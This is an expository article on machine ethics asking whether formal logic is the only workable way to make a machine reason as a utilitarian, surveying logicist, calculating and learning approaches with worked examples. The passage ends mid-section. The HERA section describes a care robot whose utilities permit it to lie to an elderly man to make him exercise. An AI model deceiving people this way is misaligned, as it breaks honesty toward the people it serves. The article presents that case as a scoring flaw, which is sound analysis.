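# Is logic the only workable way to make a machine reason as a utilitarian?

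## What a machine must do to reason as a utilitarian

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that one should always promote overall well-being, counting everyone's equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form, and Bentham thought of it as a kind of arithmetic. That makes it an obvious candidate for machine ethics, the field in which computer scientists and philosophers try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Some hold that people can trust a machine to follow such a theory only if its designers write the theory in formal logic and the machine proves what it ought to do. Others would have the machine add up the well-being each action would produce, train it towards a target, let it learn from human choices, or have a language model reason through the question in words. Judging between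 these approaches requires knowing what following the theory involves, which is much more than arithmetic.

### Act utilitarianism as a formula

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, lists four commitments that all kinds of utilitarians share. An action's outcome, and how valuable it is, is what ultimately matters about the action. That value depends only on the well-being (or welfare, or utility) of the individuals in the outcome. A given amount of well-being is worth the same whoever has it. The value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, so helping five people by some amount is five times as good as helping one person by that amount.

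Act utilitarianism applies this test to each action directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any other act open to the agent on that occasion. Rule utilitarians apply the test to general rules and then judge actions by those rules, so they might condemn stealing food for a starving child where an act utilitarian would allow it. Machine builders have mostly chosen the act version. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists seven works that use it and one that uses the rule version.

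A machine cannot see the future, so it has to work with probabilities. The usual formula tells it to choose the action *a* for which this quantity is largest:

**Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(s)**

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and P(s | a) is its probability if the machine does *a*. Each *i* is an individual whose welfare counts, and uᵢ(s) is a number for how well things go for *i* in *s*. The inner sum is the total welfare in one outcome. The outer sum multiplies each total by its probability and adds the results, which gives the expected total welfare. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives an example in which a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, because the expected numbers saved are 100 and 75.

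The formula is short because it takes so much for granted. As work for a machine and its designers, it comes to six jobs:

1. Decide whose welfare counts, which fixes the individuals that *i* runs over.
2. Say what welfare is. It might be pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods.
3. Measure it, so that each individual has a number in each outcome.
4. Compare it between individuals, so that one point for one person means the same as one point for another.
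5. Add it.
6. Predict what each action would lead to, and so which action yields the most.

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, drew up a similar inventory in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, written for a 1991 workshop. He thought a robot that judges actions by their consequences could have a description of its situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting their results, and a method of scoring those results. The formula takes the first two as given. Gips located the ethics in the scoring, which he wrote in general form as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is a person's happiness or good and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist leaves himself out, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Someone who finds equal weighting unjust can give extra weight to people who are badly off, but the result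 is a rival to utilitarianism, even though it still involves a sum.

Gips also asked who should be counted in the sum, and his candidates included strangers, fetuses, whales and robots. That question cannot be settled by adding computing power. Prediction is hard for a different reason. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) warned in *Why Machine Ethics?* that some key ethical principles look computationally intractable, because any action has essentially limitless consequences. This difficulty does not favour any one method, since neither a program that proves theorems nor one that adds can finish an endless list.

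### Ana, Ben and Cai

Suppose a machine must choose between two actions that affect three people, and suppose somebody has already put their welfare on a common scale.

| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Total | Lowest individual score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

A utilitarian machine does A, because total welfare is 11 under A and 10 under B. Ben and Cai would both vote for B, so B would win a majority vote. Someone who cares most about whoever is worst off would also pick B, because nobody's welfare falls below 3 under B. Many people would prefer B, and they may be right. But a machine that picks B from these numbers is using a rule other than adding welfare, such as counting votes or protecting the worst-off, and its designers should not call it utilitarian.

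At one point Zhong and colleagues describe act utilitarianism as seeking the best overall outcome "for the majority involved", although a few pages earlier they give the ordinary definition, the greatest net well-being for all. The slip is easy to make, and in most everyday cases the difference wouldn't matter, but here it determines the answer.

A beats B by only one point, so each job can change the answer even when the addition is correct. If the designers decide that Ben's dog counts, and the dog gets 0 from A and 2 from B, B wins by 12 to 11. If the measurement of Ana is off and A really gives her 7, B wins by 10 to 9. If Ana's points turn out to be worth half of everyone else's, B wins by 8.5 to 6.5. If A is a gamble that gives Ana her 9 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, while Ben and Cai get their 1 either way, the expected total for A is 2 + 9*p*, and the machine should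 choose A only if *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%.

In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call such open choices the "free variables" of consequentialism, and they point out that people's intuitions conflict over how to set them. Whatever the method, somebody therefore has to set these variables before an engineer can build from the instruction "make the machine a utilitarian".

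### The candidate methods

Five methods are in serious contention, and each would handle Ana, Ben and Cai differently.

With logic-based encoding, the designers write both the facts and the principle as formulas. Some formulas would give each person's welfare under each action, another would define each action's total welfare, and another would state that the machine ought to do whatever has the largest total. A reasoning program would then derive which action the machine ought to take. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check the derivation line by line.

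An ordinary program can calculate directly, without the formulas, by adding the numbers and comparing the totals. Zhong and colleagues describe an early example, a 2005 program called Jeremy. The user entered a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person and how likely that effect was, and Jeremy returned the action with the greatest net pleasure.

An objective function is a quantity that a search, planning or learning procedure is built to maximise. Designers can use total welfare, or a measurable stand-in for it, as the objective and let the procedure find behaviour that scores well. The procedure produces a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The policy might choose the option with the most welfare every time without containing anything a reader would recognise as a reason.

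In preference learning, the system records which option people choose from each of many pairs and fits a function that would explain those choices. Nobody supplies the welfare numbers. From one choice each by Ana, Ben and Cai, the system would learn that Ana prefers A and the other two prefer B, but not that Ana's stake is 6 points and Ben's is 2.

The last method is reasoning in language. Someone describes the case in ordinary words to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the model writes out considerations and an answer. It may do the sum before answering, or it may write a sensible paragraph about fairness and recommend B.

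Real systems can combine these approaches. For example, a language model can use a calculator for the addition, or translate the case into formulas for a theorem prover.

### Top-down and bottom-up

An older classification of methods in machine ethics comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In a top-down approach, the designers encode an ethical theory. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its behaviour from examples or experience, much as a child learns what is acceptable before being taught a theory. Hybrid approaches combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a review of 48 ethical machines, describes this as the field's first high-level classification, and later surveys still use it.

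A machine can start from an explicit theory, as top-down methods do, without using logic. Zhong and colleagues list logic-based and utility-based methods as separate kinds of top-down method, and Jeremy is utility-based. Someone can be convinced that a machine should start from an explicit utilitarian principle and still think that a few lines of arithmetic are enough to apply it. The survey's table has twenty-five logic-based works and five utility-based ones, so logic has attracted more researchers. But the counts reflect only what people chose to work on, the survey does not aim to be exhaustive, and many of the twenty-five have nothing to do with utilitarianism.

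The division between top-down and bottom-up is also less clear for machines that learn. Zhong and colleagues classify reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, as bottom-up. But if the designers define the reward as the sum of everyone's welfare, they supply the principle from the top and the agent learns only the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues admit that others could reasonably classify such work differently. Older surveys are a poor guide here. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that reviews of the field up to 2020 tended to leave out reinforcement learning, because most of that work came later.

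### Three meanings of "only workable"

The claim that logic is the only workable method could mean that no other method is possible, that nothing else counts as reasoning, or that no other method deserves trust. Each version needs different evidence, and one may well be true while another is false.

The claim about possibility is the boldest and the easiest to test, since a single working counterexample refutes it. Jeremy looks like one, at least for small cases in which a person types in the estimates. Prediction doesn't seem to need logic either. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, robot builders estimate consequences with a simulation inside the robot, called a consequence engine, and find it much harder to see how one would build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. Zhong and colleagues describe a robot of this type that simulates each available action and rates the danger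 to a human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). It is only a partial counterexample, because danger to a human is not total welfare and the robot has a separate layer of logic that operates when some actions are less safe for the human than others. A defender of logic might still claim that nothing else works outside toy problems, but according to the same survey, few logic-based systems have been fully implemented in real-life settings, in part because people must encode all the relevant information by hand.

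Whether anything else counts as reasoning is a more philosophical question. A lookup table with the entry "Ana, Ben, Cai: do A" gives the right answer, but nobody would say it reasons. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, thought that robots might one day act well "on the basis of their ethical understanding", which is more than acting in line with ethical standards. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that an earlier classification of his separates implicit ethical agents, whose design makes them safe, from explicit ones, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning in their decisions. By that test a theorem prover with a utilitarian axiom is explicit, and so is Jeremy, whose principle can be read in its code. The test casts much more doubt on whether trained policies reason than on whether programs that calculate do.

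A utilitarian has a particular reason not to insist too strongly on this point. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is what an agent uses to decide. Almost all utilitarians advise against adding up welfare for every choice, because the calculation is slow and error-prone, and according to the textbook, nobody is known to have defended doing so. The textbook borrows a comparison with golf, where physics governs the ball's flight but the golfer does not calculate forces before swinging. A machine could likewise meet the utilitarian criterion without calculating welfare at the moment of choice, by following rules of thumb that its designers had picked for their effect on welfare. Allen and colleagues set the matter aside for engineering purposes and ask only that machines act "as if" they were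 moral agents.

The most serious argument for logic concerns trust. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, offered formal logic as a way to rule out malicious robots taking over the world. In slides for a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) asked how people could ensure that robots always behave correctly, and how they could know this ahead of time. Jeremy's correct answer about Ana, Ben and Cai does not meet that demand, because it covers only one case. A proof about a program can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but it cannot show that an input such as Ana's 9 is accurate.

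## The case that only logic will do

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs a laboratory for AI and reasoning at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has argued for logic in machine ethics since the mid-2000s. The argument is most careful in his 2006 paper with Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello. They were thinking of hospitals and battlefields, where a robot's mistake can kill someone, and they wanted people to know in advance, from reasons stated in plain English, that a robot would follow the ethical code those people had chosen for it. They proposed that a robot should act only when it can prove, in a deontic logic that people have picked, that the action is permissible. Such a logic has operators for "ought", "may" and "must not", so a program can derive duties from formulas just as it derives other conclusions.

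### Acting only on proof

People first choose an ethical code, which might be utilitarian, Kantian or religious. The 2006 paper doesn't recommend one. A hospital could even mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based one for mercy killing. Logicians then translate the code into formulas, because machines at the time could not work directly from English. They add formulas for general truths about time, action and the like, and for facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs, works from all these formulas. The robot may take a significant action only if there is a proof that the action is at least permissible. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, so far as its obligations don't conflict.

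The authors want people to be able to read the proofs, so they prefer natural deduction, in which one supposes something and works out what follows, much as mathematicians do. Many theorem provers instead use resolution, whose output hardly anyone can follow. When the prover cannot reach a verdict, the robot stops and a human team takes over the question.

Stopping is an awkward default for a utilitarian, because waiting has consequences like any other action and in intensive care may be the worst option available. A machine that maximises welfare has to compare waiting with its other options, whereas a robot built to the 2006 plan waits whenever it cannot find a proof.

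### Three reasons for logic

The first reason is that ethicists, from Aristotle to the present, have stated their theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and reasoned about them with formal or informal logic. Bringsjord and colleagues grant that utilitarianism has to assign values to states of affairs, and that these values may well be numbers. But they hold that claims about what one ought to do, may do or must not do are declarative by definition, and that anyone who defends such a claim has to use logic.

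The second argument for logic is its record. Computer science grew out of logic, and AI textbooks still gave it a lot of space in 2006. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because it shows that logic is a good tool but leaves open whether other tools would do the same job. The record also looks less one-sided today, when machine learning is behind most of the best-known AI systems.

The third and most important reason is trust. According to this argument, engineers can establish that software deserves trust in only two ways, by running it on test cases or by proving that it will behave as expected. Testing is unreliable because the software can pass every trial and still fail on the next case. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion as long as its premises are true.

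The argument from trust, though, conflates an engineer's proof that a program meets its specification with the robot's own proof, made on the spot, that an action is permissible. An engineer could prove that a program which adds up welfare always picks the action with the largest total, even though the program only adds and compares and proves nothing. The contrast between testing and proof is therefore a good reason to prove things about ethical machines, but it takes a further argument to show that the machines themselves should reason by proof.

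### Two robots in intensive care

To show that the method works, Bringsjord and colleagues describe an imagined hospital in 2020, which was then fourteen years away. Two robots work overnight in an intensive-care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient in fair condition but severe pain, who needs a very expensive drug.

Each robot can do something bad. One can end the first patient's life support without human authorisation, to get organs for five people who will soon die without them (*term*). The other can hold back the second patient's pain medication to save money for a hospital that is short of it (*delay*). The authors rank the four possible outcomes with plus and minus signs, adding exclamation marks to strengthen either sign.

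| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the drug | +!! |
| Keeps life support on | Delays the drug | − |
| Ends life support | Gives the drug | −! |
| Ends life support | Delays the drug | −!! |

Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots. J is what the authors call a "very harsh utilitarian code", and J* extends it to the second robot. O is closer to common sense, and O* extends it to the first robot. The authors express the duties in the philosopher John Horty's logic of agency, which can state that a particular agent ought to see to something. They also assume that the robots fulfil their obligations of a strict kind. For each code, they then use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows if that code is in force.

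| Code | Robot 1's duty | Robot 2's duty | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Do *term* | None stated | No |
| O | None stated | Do not *delay* | No |
| J* | Do *term* | Do *delay* | No |
| O* | Do not *term* | Do not *delay* | Yes |

O* provably leads to the outcome marked +!!. It includes O, so robot 2 ought not to delay the drug, and it adds that robot 1 ought not to end life support. Both robots do as they ought, and their actions together give that outcome.

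J and J* fail because they require robot 1 to end life support, which rules out the best outcome. O is a decent code, but it fails because no formula determines what robot 1 will do. Robot 2 will give the drug, so the best outcome is possible, but the prover cannot derive it. Finding this kind of gap before anyone switches the robots on is useful, because a test run in which robot 1 happened to behave well would have missed it.

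However, the example offers very little evidence about utilitarian machines, because nothing in it adds up welfare. The authors left out numbers on purpose, since numbers might suggest that they were judging outcomes in a utilitarian way. J is only a formula under which robot 1 ought to do *term*, and no formula connects that duty to the five people waiting for organs or to anyone else's welfare. The proofs don't depend on what J stands for, so they would all still hold if J were described as the code of a criminal gang.

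The ranking also leaves out the five. On a crude count, ending life support takes one life and saves five, so a simple act utilitarian might rank the outcomes with *term* highest. Bringsjord and colleagues remark that some strands of act utilitarianism would approve of killing one patient for organs to save several, and that philosophers introduced rule utilitarianism as an antidote. Many utilitarians would also reject *term*, because a hospital that killed patients for their organs would soon frighten patients and produce worse consequences. But to reach that conclusion in a utilitarian way, a machine would have to estimate and weigh those consequences. In the example, people did the weighing beforehand, and logic ensures that the robots follow the result.

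### From "worth considering" to "only"

The 2006 paper calls its answer "worth considering" and does not claim that logic is the only way. Its authors see no other approach that could succeed, but that doesn't mean none exists. The word "only" in their slogan restricts what robots may do, not which methods engineers may use.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical controls will be "dangerously brittle" unless engineers build them into the operating system, the basic software on which everything else in the robot runs. Their example is a care robot with a newly installed empathy module, which obliges it to look after the needs of a poor patient. The patient needs money, which the robot can get only by selling drugs. That is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Checking each module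 separately reveals no problem, but a theorem prover that takes all the premises together finds a contradiction, so the designers learn of the conflict before the robot sells any drugs.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let the rest of the robot work by any method, even neural networks or throwing darts at a wall, provided each module comes with a logical description of what it knows, what it can do and what it treats as obligatory, optional or forbidden. In their opening summary, they even allow "any other class of systems" for mechanising moral principles in place of deontic logic. Later in the chapter, however, they hold that the ethical layer needs an expressive formal logic to analyse the modules. This would still allow a utilitarian module that only calculates, under a logical supervisor. They also admit that they had no operating-system access to real healthcare or military robots, and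 that very few people have the training to verify such software.

In the lecture *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) presented the "PAID problem", which is that an agent with power, autonomy and intelligence is dangerous. Their remedy has four steps. People pick an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, formalise them so that a prover can use them, build the result into an operating system, and install that in a robot. Utilitarianism is one of six families of theory they can choose from. As the "can" in the title suggests, the slides set out a programme for making machines safe but do not argue that every other programme must fail.

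One of the lecture's test cases adapts a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captor tells a robot that if it shoots one prisoner, the other four will go free, and that if it refuses, he will kill all five. Bringsjord and Giancola put this in their hardest category, the kind of problem that might frustrate leading machine ethicists. A program that only counts deaths can solve it easily, since one is fewer than five. Williams meant the story as an objection to utilitarianism, and a person may well think the easy answer is wrong. But the difficulty is in deciding whether to be a utilitarian. Once the designers have chosen utilitarianism, applying it to this case takes a single comparison.

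In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola imagine guns that lock themselves when firing would be unethical. In one simulation, a prover took less than a second on a laptop to show that an attacker's gun must lock. In another, it took three seconds to show that the police's guns must not. The three call for an "ecumenical outlook" and write that they would be thrilled if somebody could combine machine learning with transparent ethical principles. Their other 2021 paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, is firmer. It repeats the four steps and holds that only ethics in the operating system gives any guarantee that the chosen theory will stay in force. Like the 2015 claim, this one is about where the controls belong.

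Bringsjord and Govindarajulu made their boldest statement of this view in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper with two researchers who disagree with them. Each camp writes its own section, and in theirs they assert that it is "mathematically impossible" to automate machine ethics with machine learning alone, without formal logic. They also call for a time when only formally verified AI systems may take actions with serious ethical effects. *Only Logic Can Save Us From Powerful-and-Autonomous AI & Robots* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2026) offers a logic-based path to neutralising the threat such machines pose to humanity, and explains it through episodes of *Star Trek*.

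### From a declarative "ought" to a logical machine

In 2023, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu developed the first of the 2006 reasons into a claim of impossibility. They argue that every credible ethical principle is declarative, even one as simple as "premeditated murder is morally wrong". Applying that principle requires facts about the present case that no record of the past contains, such as what this particular person was planning. They hold that the statistical terms of machine learning cannot express such principles, so nobody can automate ethics in those terms alone.

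Even if all of that is right, it would exclude only systems that rely entirely on machine learning. It doesn't exclude Jeremy, the program that adds up a user's estimates, because Jeremy learned nothing from data. A logicist could reply that Jeremy is really doing logic, since one can recast any computation as a logical deduction. But in that sense a neural network is also doing logic, so "only logic" would no longer exclude anything a computer can do.

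It is also doubtful that declarative principles require logical machinery, because the form of a conclusion doesn't dictate the method of reaching it. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is a declarative sentence, and forecasters reach it by simulating the atmosphere with numbers. "Action A produces more welfare than action B" is declarative too, and a machine that has the welfare figures for each action can reach it by addition.

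Bringsjord and colleagues made a stronger argument in 2006 when they wrote about defending an ethical claim. If a machine refuses someone treatment, that person deserves a reason that people can state and examine. But much of the reason for a utilitarian choice is a list of who gains, who loses and by how much, with totals, and an ordinary program can print that. The program can't defend the principle behind the sum, for instance by explaining why everyone's welfare should count equally. A theorem prover with utilitarianism among its axioms can't do that either, because it assumes its axioms without proving them.

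Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make another, stronger point, that nobody can coherently call a machine-learned process unfair without a stated definition of fairness. They are right, and the same applies to calling a process utilitarian. Somebody needs an explicit standard, but it doesn't follow that the standard must be inside the machine. A court needs a written speed limit to convict a driver, but a driver can keep to the limit out of habit without having read the law.

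That leaves the argument from new circumstances. A learned system does produce answers for cases outside its training data, and people can investigate how good those answers are. The logicist reasonably worries that nothing guarantees they will be good. This is the argument from trust again. It is a serious reason for caution, but it falls well short of proving that a learned system can't reason as a utilitarian.

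### What the proofs take for granted

If trust is the real argument for logic, a lot depends on the premises the machine reasons from. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who co-wrote the 2023 paper, works on formal verification and is sympathetic to logic. She points out that a system can reason perfectly and still go wrong because of how people described the world to it.

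Dennis's example uses the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but never as something the agent intends. A smart home that follows the doctrine should turn on the lights so that a family can escape at night. But if the engineers have recorded the electricity this uses as both a harm and part of what the house intends, the system will correctly derive that it must leave the lights off. To prevent this, someone has to record the electricity use as harmless or unintended, and a theorem prover won't detect the mistake if they forget. Dennis therefore wants engineers to check the ethical information in such systems even when the reasoning is sound by construction. She also thinks the right method depends on the setting. Some environments call for rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, others need only a module of transparent rules that governs the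 rest of the system, and in a few, machine learning may be enough.

The logicists had given a partial answer in the 2021 paper on adjudication. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that perception lies outside their expertise and that their reasoning begins only once something has turned sensor data into formulas. They offer a way to reason when the reports conflict. In their example, a military squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that may contain terrorists, civilians or both. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside. Radar that sees through walls picks up two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a repair, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and shows that the two are civilians and the supposed weapon is a car engine. An adjudicating program weighs these reports and concludes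 that the strike would fail the doctrine's requirement that the good outweigh the bad by some margin.

The program reaches the right answer, but the way it does so is a little uncomfortable. Its confidence depends on how many of its sources support each side. In the end, two sources count against the strike and one counts for it, but one of the two against is the high-altitude drone, which wrongly identifies the building as empty. One step earlier, with one source on each side and one undecided, the program's confidence that the strike was wrong was at the lowest of its four levels. Every inference follows the rules, but the quality of the decision depended on sending a repaired drone back for another look, which is ordinary inductive evidence. Establishing trust by deduction was supposed to avoid relying on such evidence, but it cannot avoid it entirely in any machine that acts in the world.

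The choice of logic is also a premise. The 2006 paper discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In the paper's version, a surgeon named Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones doesn't operate. All four statements could be true together, but in standard deontic logic they imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which the logic's own axioms rule out. In an ordinary logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction. Jones's neglect of his duty would therefore leave a robot that may perform any action it can prove permissible free to do anything. The paper mentions other deontic logics that can cope with broken duties, which its authors were trying to adapt.

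Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin, first author on the 2023 paper, objects to a different part of the programme. He doubts that designers should start by picking a theory. Real cases tend to involve several principles, and some evidence suggests that people facing concrete harms waver between them. Nallur studies robots that let families and carers check on elderly people by video. A carer may need to see a patient who is in the bedroom and expects privacy, and a machine that reasons from duties may decide differently from one that adds up benefits. He would give the machine several methods of reasoning and have it use whichever principle the people affected have said they prefer for that sort of case. Engineers could also swap in better methods later, and the machine could break a rule when doing so would help someone.

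Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that they have no serious misgivings about their four steps, but they concede more here than anywhere else. After considerable effort formalising the main ethical theories, they find that any two are inconsistent with each other. They admit their own solution is not developed enough to recommend, and they are studying Nallur's work.

Nallur's objection matters less for a machine that is meant to be utilitarian than it does in general, because the machine's designers have already picked their theory. His remedy would make the machine less utilitarian, since following the principle that the people affected prefer and producing the most welfare for them can give different results, as votes and totals did for Ana, Ben and Cai. Dennis's objection is harder for a utilitarian to escape. A double-effect system needs labels for what is harmful and what is intended,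 while a utilitarian system needs a welfare figure for every individual in every outcome, and any of those figures can be wrong.

Despite their differences, the 2023 paper's four authors agree that most current systems whose decisions have ethical effects should take a "formal route" to ethical reasoning, backed by testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after release. They don't specify how much "formal" covers. An explicit sum of everyone's welfare is about as formal as ethics gets, so a program that only added might well qualify.

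## How logical systems encode utilitarian choice

In the intensive-care example, people ranked the outcomes beforehand and no formula mentioned anyone's welfare. Other researchers have written the utilitarian rule itself in logic, so a program can work out which action the rule requires. Their systems differ in where the welfare numbers enter and in who or what adds them up.

### Histories, choices and dominance

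Bringsjord and colleagues expressed their robots' duties in a logic that Horty put forward in *Agency and obligation* (1996) and later developed into a book. It is one of the "stit" logics, short for "seeing to it that", and it makes an agent's duties depend on the value of what its actions bring about. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, applied it to self-driving cars. They build up an "ought" in seven steps:

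1. Time is a tree. A moment is a point on the tree where events can branch, and a history is one complete path through it, including the whole future.
2. Every history *h* has a number, Value(*h*).
3. An action is a set of histories, namely those that are still possible once the agent has taken it. The agent can't usually pick a single history, because chance and other agents affect the result too.
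4. An agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every history in the chosen action.
5. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, each of its histories is worth at least as much as each of the other action's histories. It dominates the other if the reverse doesn't also hold.
6. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it.
7. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if every optimal action guarantees it.

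Suppose action A gives Ana, Ben and Cai utilities of 9, 1 and 1, and action B gives them 3, 3 and 4. If nothing else can affect the result, A contains a single history worth 11 and B a single history worth 10. A dominates B, so the machine ought to do A. This is the utilitarian answer, but someone had to add up each action's utilities before the logic could compare the actions.

Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book of the same name, points out that giving each history one value for everybody assumes that someone has already combined everyone's welfare into one ranking. Bartha shows the problem with one of Horty's own examples. You can keep $5 or stake it on a coin toss that leaves you with $10 or nothing. The best history is the one where you bet and win, so a logic based only on the best possible worlds implies that you ought to bet. Horty's logic avoids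 this because you might lose, so betting doesn't dominate keeping the money. But these values reflect only the gambler's welfare. If the bookmaker's welfare counts equally, and a dollar is worth the same to both, all the outcomes are equally good.

The last three steps depend only on which of two values is larger, so changing 11 and 10 to 1,000 and 1 would leave every duty as it was. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues restate the logic in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* with just a ranking of possible worlds, and use numbers only for convenience.

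A theorem prover needs axioms, and the logician Yuko Murakami supplied them for Horty's logic. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) reports that Bringsjord and colleagues encoded her system in a prover called Athena. Formulas in this logic can state that an agent sees to something, or ought to, but they have no symbol for the value of a history, because the values belong to the trees that give the formulas their meaning. A prover can therefore derive what follows from a duty, but it can't derive the duty itself from values such as 11 and 10, so someone had to write Robot 1's duty to end life support into the hospital example as a premise.

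A model checker, by contrast, takes one particular tree, including its values, and checks which formulas are true in it, so it can derive duties from numbers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote one for Horty's logic, but people still have to supply the numbers. In one of their examples, a car is stuck behind a slower one and can either stay there or overtake in the opposite lane. They judge that staying is better because it removes the risk of a head-on collision, and then choose values for the histories to match that judgment.

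### Adding up consequences in HERA

HERA, a software library whose name stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", does the adding itself. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, ask designers to describe a situation as a causal model. The model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, each of which is either true or false. An equation for each consequence states what would bring it about, and whole numbers give the utilities. HERA works out which consequences hold under each action, adds their utilities, and permits an action *p* only if this formula is true:

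**u(all that holds if the agent does p) ≥ u(all that holds if the agent does q), for every available q**

In one HERA example, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. Three equations model the situation: the boat sinks if nobody throws him out, he dies if they throw him out or the boat sinks, and the other three die if the boat sinks. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1. HERA calculates from the equations that the biggest person dies either way. Throwing him out scores −1 + 3 = 2 and doing nothing scores −1 − 3 = −4, so the formula permits only throwing him out.

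A simpler model is enough for Ana, Ben and Cai, because their welfare depends directly on the action. Every consequence must be true or false, so each level of welfare needs its own entry.

| Consequence | Holds if the machine does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is at 9 | A | 9 |
| Ben is at 1 | A | 1 |
| Cai is at 1 | A | 1 |
| Ana is at 3 | B | 3 |
| Ben is at 3 | B | 3 |
| Cai is at 4 | B | 4 |

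A consequence that doesn't hold adds nothing to the total. If the machine does A, the first three consequences are true and the total is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. If it does B, the other three are true and the total is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. A satisfies the formula because 11 is at least 10. B fails because 10 is less than 11, so only A is permissible. People supplied all the numbers that the program adds here.

The names in the table are only labels. HERA cannot represent that "Ana is at 9" and "Ana is at 3" are about the same person, or that the case involves three people. If the designers forgot both lines about Ana, the same formula would permit only B, by 7 to 2, without any warning. Lindner and colleagues list the absence of individuals as a limitation. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) added the people whom an action affects, so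 that HERA could test whether the action treats anyone merely as a means. The 2018 models record whether each person gains or loses, but not how much. A utilitarian needs those amounts as well as the people, and the 2017 models include only the amounts.

Hand-written utilities can also mislead in less obvious ways. In another of the 2017 examples, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief gets −1, good health gets +5 and poor health gets −5. Because the lie turns a −5 into a +5, health counts ten times as much as the deception, not five times as it first appears. A designer who thought the deception was worse than poor health might score it at −7, but HERA would still permit the lie, because lying would total −2 and not lying −5.

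### Answer set programming

An answer set program is a collection of rules of the form "A is true if B is true and nothing shows that C is true". A solver looks for a set of conclusions that fits all the rules. The condition on C is useful in ethics because it allows exceptions. For instance, an action can count as permissible unless something shows that it isn't.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides moral judgement into four parts. Its program simulates what happens after each action, traces what caused what, scores the resulting events as good or bad, and applies an ethical theory to the scores. The causal rules treat a condition as a consequence of an event that brings it about, and an event as a consequence of a condition it required. By chaining these links, the program can trace a cure or a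 death back to a doctor's decision to give a drug.

To score an event, the program multiplies the number of people involved by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. It adds up the good results, subtracts the bad ones, and then totals the scores of everything an action causes. The act-utilitarian rule takes one line:

`imp(actUti,A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1<N2.`

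One rule makes an action impermissible if another action has a higher total, and a second rule makes all remaining actions permissible. The group weights could make a child count for more than an adult, so utilitarian designers have to set them all equal, as Berreby and colleagues do in their worked example.

In that example, a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The table shows what each would do to 100 patients. The last two columns give each treatment's total under two accounts of what is good.

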